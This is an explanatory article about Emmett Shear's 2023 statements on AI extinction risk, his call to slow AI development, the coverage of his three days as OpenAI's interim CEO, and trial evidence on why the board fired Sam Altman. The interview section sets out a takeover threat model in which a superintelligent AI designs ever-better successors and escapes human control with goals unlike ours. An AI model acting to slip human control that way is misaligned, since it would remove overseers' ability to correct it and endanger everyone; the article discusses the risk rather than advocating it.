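# Emmett Shear's 2023 remarks on AI risk and slowing AI, and their return when he became OpenAI's interim CEO

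## What Emmett Shear said about AI before OpenAI hired him

Emmett Shear is an American internet entrepreneur who co-founded the video-streaming service Twitch. In November 2023, he spent about three days as interim chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. According to Henshall's *Who Is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's New CEO?* (2023), he graduated from Yale, joined the first class of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and ran Twitch before and after Amazon bought it for $970 million in 2014. He resigned from Twitch in March 2023.

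Shear joined OpenAI during a fight over who should lead it. On Friday 17 November the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired chief executive Sam Altman, claiming that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and replaced him with chief technology officer Mira Murati. Talks over the weekend about Altman's return failed. On the evening of Sunday 19 November the board appointed Shear, and shortly afterwards Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, announced that it would hire Altman. On Monday more than 500 of roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Late on Tuesday 21 November the parties agreed on Altman's return, and Shear wrote that he was "deeply pleased by this result", as Fortune (2023) reported. Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI CEO* put his tenure at 55 hours and 32 minutes.

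Shear's earlier remarks on AI were circulating widely within hours of his appointment. A few terms help in understanding them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system about as capable as a person at most mental work. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe; people who give one often don't specify the period it covers or exactly what counts as doom. "Doomer" is an often hostile label for someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants AI and other technology to develop as fast as possible.

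### Posts on e/acc and Meta, April and June 2023

Shear began by criticizing the accelerationists. On 19 April 2023 he described e/acc on X as "the movement that rejects reality" and accused its followers of proceeding in "the most convenient and self-enriching way" whatever the consequences. He was criticizing their motives and made no argument there about AI risk. His later posts show that he was not hostile to fast technological progress in general. VICE's *'I'm a Doomer'*, published around the time of his appointment, is the fullest collection of these posts.

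In June he praised Meta, the owner of Facebook, for "not making cutting edge frontier models" and for "staying well within established bounds of safety". He called Meta "in many ways, the only company taking AI safety truly seriously!" The exclamation mark could suggest irony, since a company may stay behind the frontier for reasons unrelated to caution. Taken at face value, the post credits Meta with safety for what it refrained from building, rather than for the tests or filters it added to its products. Shear's September post on slowing down applies much the same standard to the whole field.

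### The Logan Bartlett interview, 16 June 2023

Most of the remarks that journalists quoted in November come from one podcast episode, The Logan Bartlett Show's *EP 69* (2023), which Logan Bartlett, a software investor, released on 16 June. Williams (2023), in *Emmett Shear, OpenAI's 3rd chief executive in 3 days*, correctly placed the remarks in June, while Gizmodo wrote "four months ago", which points to July. The episode runs for two hours and 23 minutes. Shear and Bartlett discussed Twitch, management, remote work and Y Combinator for the first hour and three quarters, then AI for just under 19 minutes, and then "being a techno optimist" for a further 14 minutes.

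Shear's argument starts from the claim that intelligence is power. Humans dominate the planet, he said, "pretty much entirely because we're smarter than the other creatures". Strength and speed are of little use to an animal against a species that can plan, build tools and cooperate. By the same reasoning, humans would have little control over something that was as far beyond them in intelligence as they are beyond other animals.

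He then argued that a sufficiently capable AI system could design other AI systems, since that is also mental work. It could design a better successor, which could design a better one still, and at some point people might lose any hope of controlling the process. BGR's *OpenAI's new CEO Emmett Shear* (2023) reported that he acknowledged this fear on the show. He called that kind of intelligence "an intrinsically very dangerous thing".

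The argument also assumes that a very powerful machine's goals may differ from ours, since a machine that shared our goals would do us no harm. Researchers use the term alignment for the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human interests. If nobody solves it before a system outgrows human control, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. For this part of the argument, Shear relied on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher who has long warned of human extinction and whose work Shear knew well. "I buy his doom argument", he told Bartlett. "I buy the chain and the logic."

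Shear was less confident than Yudkowsky, who, in Shear's summary, thinks "we're all doomed for sure". Shear put the chance between 5 and 50 percent. A person can agree that a conclusion follows from its premises and still doubt the premises, and all three steps here are open to doubt. Human dominance may owe as much to numbers and institutions as to raw intelligence, self-improvement may run into shortages of hardware or data, and engineers may get the goals right. If someone gives each step an 80 percent chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three hold is about 51 percent. At 37 percent for each step, it is about 5 percent. Shear offered no such calculation, but it shows how moderate doubts about the steps can produce estimates across his entire range.

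He was much less guarded about the size of the loss. He spoke of "the potential destruction of all value in the light cone". In physics, the light cone is the part of space and time that anything starting from here could ever reach. He had in mind a catastrophe that would wipe out humans and any other species in its path, and he compared it to "a universe-destroying bomb".

Shear's most widely repeated line, that the risk "should cause you to shit your pants", was a reply to Bartlett. Bartlett had cited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, and then remarked that most AI researchers seem to give some percentage for catastrophe. Accounts of the Christiano figure differ. BGR took 22 percent for an AI takeover from an essay by Christiano, while AIPressRoom's *OpenAI's New CEO Said Something Terrifying a Few Months Ago*, a repost of an article from the news site Futurism,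 reported that Bartlett cited 25 to 50 percent. In either case, Shear was reacting to people who build the technology putting the danger at anything like these levels, which is a more modest claim than a forecast of his own. He later shared part of the interview on X and wrote that it "more or less captures my high level beliefs around AI".

### The range of 5 to 50 percent

404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic* quotes the estimate most fully. Shear called his p(doom) "my bid-ask spread" and said it was wide "because I have a lot of uncertainty". In trading, a bid-ask spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller accepts.

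A hypothetical contract that pays 1 dollar if AI brings catastrophe, and nothing otherwise, can illustrate Shear's figures. Nobody could collect on it, but it gives the numbers a meaning. A trader who puts the chance at exactly 20 percent would buy the contract at any price below 20 cents and sell it at any price above that. Shear, on his figures, would buy at 5 cents or less, sell at 50 cents or more, and do neither at prices in between.

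So Shear commits himself only to a chance of at least 5 percent and at most 50 percent. His estimate is not 50 percent, nor is it the midpoint of 27.5 percent, since at 27.5 cents he would neither buy nor sell. A newspaper that reports "up to 50 percent" leaves out his lower bound.

Shear explained the habit in an interview with the financial technology company Mercury a month after he left OpenAI. "I don't believe in point estimates for probabilities", he said in *If AI were up to Emmett Shear* (2023). He argued that a transaction has a price but a commodity has only a spread, and that a person's beliefs should work the same way. He also likened such ranges to confidence intervals. That comparison fits a single unrepeatable catastrophe less well than it fits a date or a distance, which has a true value for the interval to capture. The trading comparison is therefore the clearer guide to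 what he meant in June.

Shear's range of 5 to 50 percent is narrow enough to settle some decisions but too wide to settle others. A precaution that would eliminate the risk is worth taking anywhere in that range if it sacrifices one hundredth of what the catastrophe would destroy. If it sacrifices one quarter, it is worth taking at 50 percent but not at 5 percent.

### Safetyist, techno-optimist, doomer

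Over the summer Shear began to label his own views. In a July thread, another user argued that e/acc was turning into plain optimism about technology. Shear replied that techno-optimism "doesn't run counter to AI Safetyism at all". He considered himself an AI safetyist, a looser label than doomer for someone who wants AI developed with strong attention to its dangers. He wrote that he was a techno-optimist who also saw "a chance" that human-level AGI would be "catastrophically dangerous".

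VICE took its headline from the August post. Someone had called doomerism "primitive", and Shear replied that he was a doomer but "basically e/acc on literally everything except the attempt to build" human-level AGI. In a follow-up he wrote that "AGI is a pit trap with spikes we have to avoid" on the way to progress, and that thinking AGI dangerous "simply does NOT equate to primitivism". The only technology he excepted was the one that OpenAI, which hired him three months later, had declared it its purpose to build.

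"Doomer" in this usage can describe someone who fears catastrophe without expecting it. Shear put his p(doom) at 50 percent at most, so he never held that catastrophe was the likelier outcome. Someone who sees a one in five chance of losing everything can be badly frightened and still expect things to go well. On 11 September he discussed the subject again with Shaan Puri on the business podcast My First Million, in an episode whose title included "AI Doomsday Odds". My First Million's *Emmett Shear* (2023) lists about 16 minutes under the heading "Is AI going to kill us all?"

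### From a speed of 10 to "1-2"

In the same month, Shear wrote on X that he was "in favor of slowing down". He distinguished this from a pause, which would completely, if temporarily, stop the development of more capable systems. If the current speed was 10, he wrote, a pause meant going to 0, and "I think we should aim for a 1-2 instead."

Slowing from 10 to 2 is a cut of 80 percent, and slowing from 10 to 1 is a cut of 90 percent. At those speeds, a year of progress at the 2023 pace would take five to ten years. Such a slowdown is far closer to a pause than to business as usual, but it differs from a pause because laboratories would still build somewhat more capable systems and could study each one before making the next.

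The post, as VICE quoted it, doesn't define what the 10 measures. Speed could refer to the computing power used for the largest models, the interval between new models, test scores or the number of researchers at work. If computing power for the largest models doubles every year, cutting the pace of doubling by 80 to 90 percent would mean one doubling every five to ten years, so the largest models would still grow. Cutting the computing power itself by the same percentages would mean going back to smaller models than those already in use. Shear also didn't say who would impose the limit, or when or under what conditions it would be lifted. The figures are best read loosely, as a call to slow down a great deal without stopping.

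### Permanent tyranny or a coin flip

According to AIPressRoom, in the year before his appointment Shear also replied to another user's poll asking whether people would prefer someone evil taking over the world or AI destroying all of humanity. He said the Nazis were "very evil", but that he would rather accept permanent world rule by "the actual literal Nazis" than "flip a coin on the end of all value".

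Shear had changed the terms of the poll as AIPressRoom described it. Almost anyone might prefer a terrible government to certain extinction. Shear instead compared it with a coin flip between extinction and a good future, and choosing tyranny over that coin flip shows a much stronger preference. If the good future is worth 1 and the loss of everything 0, the coin flip is worth one half on average. Someone who goes by averages and prefers permanent Nazi rule must therefore think it keeps more than half the value of a good future.

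That is hard to believe of a world under the Nazis, but two assumptions could make it easier to accept. The first is aversion to risk. If a person's satisfaction rises with the square root of value, the coin flip still yields one half in satisfaction on average, but the tyranny needs a value of only a little over one quarter to beat it, because the square root of one quarter is one half. The second is that "all value", which echoes the interview with Bartlett, covers more than humanity. If losing the flip destroys every other species within reach as well as humanity, then a human tyranny, however vile, ranks higher on the scale because it leaves much of the universe untouched.

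The comparison in the post depends as much on the odds as on the Nazis. An even chance of catastrophe is the top of the range Shear gave Bartlett. At the bottom of that range, 5 percent, the gamble is worth 0.95 on average, and Shear would have to rate the tyranny above that to still prefer it. The post doesn't commit him to that view. He was stating how bad the end of all value would be, and he did not claim that building AGI was a coin flip.

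### November 2023 and the question of regulation

In his last posts before his appointment, a day before the turmoil at OpenAI began, Shear replied to an article about replacing expensive executives with software, Williams reported. He wrote that "most of the CEO job" was "very automatable", apart from the occasional key decision, and he expected automated management to produce "flatter and more dynamic organizations". He was talking about AI short of human level, with the techno-optimism he had expressed in July and no dread.

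On 18 November, after Altman's removal and a day before his own appointment, Shear posted a chart of the factions in the AI debate. It defines a doomer as someone who wants to "slow down capabilities research", meaning work that makes AI systems more capable. A safetyist wants to "regulate to require safety and anti-bias", which concerns rules for products rather than the pace of research. Shear had claimed both labels during the summer, but by the chart's definitions his September post makes him primarily a doomer.

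IT World Canada wrote that in an interview four months earlier Shear had said he was generally opposed to regulation of technology. That is a paraphrase, and his own posts only partly support it. He called himself "basically e/acc" on everything except AGI, which suggests a dislike of rules for technology in general. On AGI, however, he had adopted the safetyist label in July, and his chart later tied that label to regulation. He did not call for a particular law in any of these posts, or say whether governments, the laboratories themselves or some agreement between them should bring the speed down from 10.

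## How the remarks spread in November 2023 and who objected

News of Shear's appointment broke late on Sunday 19 November 2023. Fortune's report, *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023), is timestamped 8:55 p.m. Pacific time. At about 9:32 p.m., according to the time encoded in the post's identification number, AI newsletter writer Rowan Cheung posted a clip on X of Shear discussing human extinction in the Logan Bartlett interview. People following the story on X could therefore watch the clip for about three and a half hours before Shear published his plan for OpenAI, at about 1 a.m.

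Journalists soon used the clip as a source. Henshall's profile of Shear, published in Time at 10:28 on Monday morning, Pacific time, said he had spoken publicly about existential risk and linked to two posts as support, Cheung's and one that Shear had written on the day the episode came out. Reporters also had a reason to look for such material, because AI safety was already part of the coverage of Altman's dismissal. On Friday evening, hours after the dismissal, The Information had run a briefing headed "OpenAI Leaders Split on AI 'Safety' Before Ousting Altman", which is listed among the briefings on its *OpenAI's PR Challenge*.

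### What the coverage kept and left out

Clips from June could not include Shear's distinction between a slowdown and a pause, because he posted it in September. A clip about AI risk would probably also leave out his enthusiasm for technology in general, since he and Bartlett discussed techno-optimism only after they had finished with AI.

Headline writers shortened the remarks further. VICE quoted only "I'm a Doomer" in its headline and put the rest of Shear's August sentence in the article. Futurism's headline was that he had said "Something Terrifying". BGR wrote that "an AI doomer has taken the reins", while Rappler called him "an outspoken advocate of safety". Two Fortune headlines were unrelated to catastrophe. Williams led with Shear's view that software could do much of a chief executive's job, and *OpenAI's new CEO once labeled himself 'super opinionated'* (Taylor, 2023) led with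 a complaint about his internship at Microsoft.

More articles gave the full range of 5 to 50 percent than these headlines might suggest. 404 Media put both figures in the line under its headline. Both also appear in ABC News's *What to know about new OpenAI interim CEO Emmett Shear* (Zahn, 2023) and The Mary Sue's *OpenAI Has a New Interim CEO*. The table compares seven articles on the three points that a clip or headline could most easily leave out.

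| Article | Both ends of the range | Slowdown distinguished from pause | Enthusiasm for other technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICE | No figure | Yes | Yes |
| 404 Media | Yes | No | No |
| Henshall | No figure | No | No |
| Zahn | Yes | No | No |
| The Mary Sue | Yes | Yes | No |
| Williams | No figure | No | In part |
| Gizmodo | Yes | No | No |

None of the seven articles gave readers all three. Four reported Shear's full range of 5 to 50 percent and the other three gave no number, so these articles don't support the suspicion that the press reported the 50 and left out the 5. Williams, one of those three, quoted Shear's crudest line about the risk without an estimate, so readers could not have guessed that his range began at 5 percent.

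Only two of the seven explained that he wanted a slowdown rather than a pause, and only VICE described his broader enthusiasm for technology. These omissions mattered more because he was about to run a technology company. A reader who knew the range but not the posts from July and August could easily have thought he opposed technology in general.

### A slowdown advocate at a company in a race

Some critics thought that a man who wanted AI slowed could not lead a company racing to build it. OpenAI's mission was to bring about AGI that benefits humanity, and it was trying to build that AGI itself. Two months before becoming its new chief executive, Shear had proposed slowing the field by 80 to 90 percent. Staff, customers and investors could reasonably ask whether he would now slow OpenAI down.

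Someone who shares all of Shear's fears can still object that if one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals carry on and it loses its say in how the most capable systems get built. The rivals were not slowing down. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, founder of the AI start-up Inflection, called the events at OpenAI "so sad", said his own company was scaling up, and invited people to "Come run with us!"

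The investor Vinod Khosla went furthest in public. VentureBeat reported, in an update timed 1:35 p.m. and apparently added on Monday, that he had started a social media campaign for Shear's resignation. VentureBeat did not give his reasons, but an opinion piece he published around the same time suggests them. The line under the headline of *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence* blames "misplaced concern about existential risk" for holding back human potential. In a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of AI*, Khosla accused the directors of a "religion of 'effective altruism'" (a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, part of which gives priority to preventing AI catastrophe). He feared they could have delayed benefits such as free doctors for everyone. Those criticisms were aimed at the board, and he may have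 wanted Shear gone mainly because the board had appointed him.

In December, at a conference that Fortune (2023) organised and covered, Khosla said that sentient AI was about as likely to kill humanity as an asteroid was, and that China was a greater risk by "orders of magnitude". If he is right about the odds, a slowdown would withhold medicine and income from people now alive while averting almost no risk. But that argument depends almost entirely on the odds. Shear's lowest figure, 5 percent, is thousands of times higher than the usual estimates for a civilisation-ending asteroid in the coming century, and Fortune reported no reasons from Khosla for the comparison. Khosla was also the first venture investor in OpenAI, so he stood to gain if it moved quickly.

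Several writers pointed out that Shear's fears were common among people who build AI. Altman himself had signed the May 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Futurism called him "probably the biggest-deal signatory on the list". In the same month, Bove (2023), in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, reported Paul Christiano's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. Bartlett had cited Christiano to Shear, and Christiano's estimate falls inside Shear's range. The Mary Sue noted that Altman held a similar view of the danger and "continued forging ahead", which made it hard to predict what Shear would do from his beliefs.

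This answers the objection to Shear's p(doom), since the same standard would have disqualified Altman, but not the objection to the September post. Signing a statement that extinction deserves attention doesn't commit anyone to a speed of "1-2", and VICE described Altman as focused on releasing ChatGPT and developing new tools quickly.

Shear said little in reply. When he took the job, he wrote that he wasn't "crazy enough" to do so without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models, which Henshall read as a "business-led approach". Asked about AI safety, he answered only "It's important", according to The Mary Sue. Neither remark withdrew the September post. A company can sell its existing models while training their successors more slowly, so the first remark could reassure customers but not researchers who wanted to build the next model.

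### His judgement and the board's vetting

VentureBeat instead argued that Shear's posts cast doubt on his judgement and asked, "Was he properly vetted?" Its examples included the post about the Nazis. Old posts on unrelated subjects also circulated.

On this view, the content of his opinions hardly matters. The board had appointed Shear to calm a company in crisis, and a person in that position has to be careful in public. Yet in July he had written that every paycheck from his internship at Microsoft felt like payment for "a little chunk of my soul". Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to *OpenAI's new 'super opinionated' CEO Emmett Shear*, a Bloomberg report published in the South China Morning Post. Bloomberg warned that his "apparent lack of filter may create problems". The post about the Nazis, for example, needs more explanation than a new chief executive can usually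 give a worried customer.

In his favour, Shear wrote these posts when he had no company to speak for. His profile on X had described him as "super opinionated", and on Monday he replaced the phrase with "interim CEO of OpenAI". In a conventional statement that day, he wrote that the partnership with Microsoft "remains strong" and promised to spend his first month talking to employees, partners, investors and customers. Bloomberg reported that he hung up on a reporter.

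Taylor asked Microsoft about the posts and got no answer. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had said that the company looked forward to "getting to know Emmett Shear", but he wrote this just before midnight on Sunday, while announcing that Altman would join Microsoft. The articles about Shear's posts came later, so Nadella's statement doesn't show what Microsoft thought of them. On Monday Nadella told the broadcaster CNBC that he was "open to both options", Altman at Microsoft or back at OpenAI, and that the choice depended on OpenAI's people. He gave no sign that the joke about an internship affected the decision.

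The board had little time to vet Shear. Zahn reported that Shear received the offer only hours before he announced that he had accepted it. According to Gizmodo, other technology executives had reportedly turned the job down, including Nat Friedman, formerly of GitHub, and Alex Wang of Scale AI. The rush explains a thin check but doesn't fully excuse it, because anyone could have found Shear's public posts in an evening.

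Gizmodo accused the board of a "lack of due diligence" and recommended deleting an incoming executive's awkward posts. In the same article, it said there was no doubt that the directors picked Shear for his doomer views. If so, they knew his views on AI and could only have missed his posts on other subjects. Deleting posts would have achieved little anyway, because his most quoted remarks came from a podcast on someone else's channel. None of these articles establishes which posts the directors had read.

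### The employees' letter

OpenAI's staff put far more pressure on the board than any critic of Shear's posts did. More than 500 people had signed an open letter when Henshall wrote on Monday morning, and about 600 had when Zahn wrote. By the end of the day, 747 of the company's 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed, according to The Irish Times. The signatories included Murati, whom Shear had just replaced, and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to fire Altman.

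They demanded that every remaining director resign, that the board appoint new independent directors, and that it reinstate Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who had resigned after Altman's dismissal. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* names two people the staff suggested as directors, Bret Taylor and Will Hurd. The signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, if the board refused.

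The employees' reasons concerned the board's conduct. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes them telling the directors that the way they had removed Altman and Brockman had "undermined our mission and company", and that they had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations. Fortune (2023) reported that the employees also accused the board of negotiating in bad faith. BusinessCloud quotes their claim that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This claim comes closest to a dispute about AI risk, since a director might accept the end of OpenAI rather than see it build something dangerous. But the employees attributed this view to the board and did not attribute anything similar to Shear.

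The employees did not name Shear or mention his views. They referred to him only indirectly, when they complained that the board "again replaced interim CEO Mira Murati against the best interests of the company". Murati had been trying to bring Altman back. By the employees' account, OpenAI's leaders had urged the directors to resign before the board replaced her, so the central demand predated Shear's appointment.

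OpenAI employees declined an all-hands meeting with Shear and answered the invitation with a "fuck you" emoji, according to reporting by The Verge that the Daily Beast summarises in *OpenAI Employees Replied 'Fuck You' When Asked to Meet New CEO*. Neither that article nor Gizmodo's mention of the emoji connects the gesture with AI risk. In private texts from the same days, Murati told Altman that a "rando Twitch guy" would replace him. The court saw the texts in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Her phrase describes Shear as an outsider with no standing in the field and doesn't mention AI doom.

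### Whether the backlash shortened his tenure

Most of the press coverage appeared too late to have caused the revolt. The Information reported the letter at 6:49 on Monday morning, Pacific time. Time's profile appeared more than three and a half hours later, VentureBeat's note on Khosla in the afternoon, and the Fortune articles by Taylor and Williams on Tuesday. Cheung's clip is harder to rule out as a cause, because it had been on X for nine hours when The Information reported the letter, and some signatories may well have watched it before they signed.

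Even so, employees would have signed the letter without the clip. They wanted Altman back, and no other chief executive would have satisfied them, even one who wanted to develop AI faster. The objections to Shear's remarks would have been much less likely to change the outcome without the employee revolt. Khosla and a handful of unflattering articles would have had only two days to sway directors who had just chosen Shear and had already resisted a weekend of pressure from investors.

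His remarks could still have made it harder for him to win over the staff. A less controversial outsider might have persuaded some of them to wait, but there was hardly time for anyone to try. Late on Monday Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told employees in a memo, quoted by Time, that "intense discussions" to unify the company were under way and that managers were in touch with Altman, Shear and the board. Altman was therefore already part of the talks barely a day after Shear's appointment. Murati has since said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to prevent it, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of her remarks at a Bloomberg conference. The revolt over Altman's firing is enough to explain why Shear left so soon, and none of the coverage shows an employee, a director or Microsoft citing Shear's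 views on AI as a reason.

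## Whether hiring Shear showed that the board wanted to slow OpenAI down

According to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, four directors signed Altman's termination document on 16 November 2023: Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Toner was an AI policy researcher, McCauley a technology entrepreneur and D'Angelo the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. Three days later the board appointed Shear, who had called for AI to slow down, and some observers concluded that the directors wanted the same. Others hold that the directors had simply stopped trusting Altman. A third view is that this distrust came partly from what he told them about safety checks.

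Much of the evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission and went to trial in spring 2026. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, while OpenAI's lawyers questioned the directors' competence and their links to a rival. Neither side had much reason to ask about Shear. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict doesn't settle why the board fired Altman.

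### Signs that the board wanted a slowdown

Tech Newsday's *Twitch Co-Founder Emmett Shear Appointed as Interim CEO of OpenAI* (2023) was quick to suggest, on 20 November, that "one key to why Shear was chosen" might lie in his podcast remarks about AI. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* cited an unnamed Bloomberg source who said that Altman and the board disagreed about safety, commercialisation and the speed of development. If that disagreement led to Altman's firing, Shear looks like the natural replacement. But a board can disagree with a chief executive about speed and fire him for something else, and nobody can check what the anonymous source was in a position to know.

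Critics such as Khosla also pointed to effective altruism. Toner had links to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk with close ties to the movement. When OpenAI's lawyer raised this in October 2025, Sutskever said he had only "vague knowledge" of it, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He had a clearer memory of an article Toner published in October 2023, which he said praised Anthropic, a rival AI company. He thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. Toner's links to Open Philanthropy make it likely that she took AI risk seriously, but so did Altman, at least in public.

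Sutskever also confirmed the most striking claim in the employees' letter, that executives had been told letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. He said Toner made the remark at a meeting where executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent, and Sutskever recalled that she put it even more directly than that.

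The company was only a means to that mission, and a director who takes this literally must accept that the company could become expendable. Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which he would agree, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. Toner was responding to pressure to take Altman back, and her answer shows that she would risk the company to keep him out. She could still have wanted OpenAI to develop AI just as fast under someone else.

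Sutskever's account of a possible merger is more suggestive. He testified that on the weekend after the firing, Anthropic and the board discussed merging the two companies and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge. He said he was "very unhappy" about it, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic saw practical obstacles. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI* that Toner disputes this version, and he finds her denial highly credible.

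Anthropic was also building advanced models. A merger might have eased the race by removing a competitor, but it would also have combined the two laboratories' staff and computers. Even if Sutskever is right, his account is better evidence of whom the directors trusted than of how fast they wanted AI to develop.

### Signs that the board had lost trust in Altman

The directors' explanation hardly changed between 2023 and the trial. On the Sunday they appointed Shear, they said Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, Field reports. McCauley testified in 2026 that the board had "buckets of concerns", which The Mendocino Voice (2026) lists as resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" with no single decisive act, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*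 (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

Several of Toner's examples had nothing to do with AI risk. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes her deposition on three of them:

- In April 2023 Altman proposed that D'Angelo leave the board over a conflict of interest, because Quora had a product that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training its own advanced models would disqualify someone. Toner suspected that Altman wanted D'Angelo gone because he had become a more active director.
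- Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, although he sat on the board as a supposedly independent director. He testified that he held the position temporarily, for tax reasons, and never received money from the fund.
- Altman suggested giving several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, whom he still expected to return to the board. He dropped the idea when Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

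Sutskever's 52-page memo to the other three directors opened with a similar complaint, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs", and setting them against one another. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That happened after several directors left for different reasons. The timing of the firing can therefore be explained without a new model or a sudden fear about AI.

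Sutskever had reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Heath reports that Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested shares when the board fired Altman, and Sutskever testified that he still had a stake and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. This makes his testimony about the memo more credible, since it hurts the company's chief executive. His account of the merger should be treated with more caution because it embarrasses Toner and suits OpenAI.

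Shear supported the same explanation. In his statement of 20 November, he wrote that he had "checked on the reasoning behind the change" before taking the job. He said the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that". Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* prints the statement in full.

Some readers argued that Shear would have left out the word "specific" if safety had played no part, so he must have been avoiding a broader denial that he couldn't honestly make. The point is fair, since the sentence was carefully worded, but it doesn't fit well with the second half of that sentence, and in December Shear dropped the qualification. He told Mercury that Altman and the board had no significant difference over "timelines, danger, or anything like that", and that he thought the dispute "had nothing to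 do with that".

When Shear wrote the first statement, he needed to calm customers and staff. By December he had left OpenAI and had less to gain from reassuring them. But he had never watched Altman and the directors work together. He knew what they told him over a few days, and he admitted that he had no access to "what's going on in anyone's brain".

The law firm WilmerHale had far better access. It could question the former directors and read internal documents when it reviewed the firing for Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the two members of a special committee of the new board. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firing resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business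 partners. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

That is about as direct an answer about pace as anyone has given. It also suited OpenAI, which had taken Altman back and would not have welcomed a finding that its directors had fired him to make AI safer. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director. Robertson and colleagues report that Shivon Zilis, another former director, complained at the trial that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Zilis is the mother of some of Musk's children, so she had an interest of her own. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

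Toner and McCauley also blamed a loss of trust, so the finding doesn't rest on OpenAI's word alone. They lost their seats when Altman returned and had no reason to protect him or the company. If they had removed him to slow AI down, they could have defended that publicly as a matter of principle. They could also have had a reason to hide it, since a dispute about honesty is easier to defend to the public than an attempt to hold back a popular product, but they would then have had to keep up the pretence under oath.

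### Where trust and safety overlap

The directors thought Altman had misled them about safety, among other things. In a podcast in May 2024, Toner said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could hardly tell how well those processes worked. She and McCauley had just argued in The Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself, Fortune (2024) reported.

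McCauley's deposition is more detailed. A lawyer named six incidents in turn, and she confirmed that each had contributed to the decision:

| Incident, as the lawyer described it | Connection with safety |
|---|---|
| Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board | Direct |
| He said the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 | Direct |
| He did not disclose a GPT-4 test in India that went ahead without safety review | Direct |
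| He did not inform the board before ChatGPT's release | Indirect |
| He misreported McCauley as saying that Toner should leave the board | None |
| He misreported legal advice that GPT-4 Turbo did not need safety review | Direct |

The "safety board" here is the deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviewed new models before release, not the board of directors. Four of the six incidents directly concern safety oversight. But the descriptions are the lawyer's, and McCauley softened the first. She said the failure to add independent members and a safety expert had "exacerbated our concerns", which makes it one of the background causes.

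Murati, the main witness on GPT-4 Turbo, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department saw no need for the safety board to review the model. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the department, and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. She described this more mildly as a "misalignment" between the two men.

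The other directors also seem to have learned of this incident from Murati. Sutskever put it in his memo, but he got the screenshots for that section from her and never spoke to Kwon. He testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, and that he had only thought he knew whether Altman wanted it to. McCauley said she had seen "screenshots to that effect". The evidence may therefore come mostly from one person, although three people appear to provide it. Murati had little obvious reason to invent it, since she later campaigned for Altman's return, and in the same deposition she described her own concerns as "completely management related".

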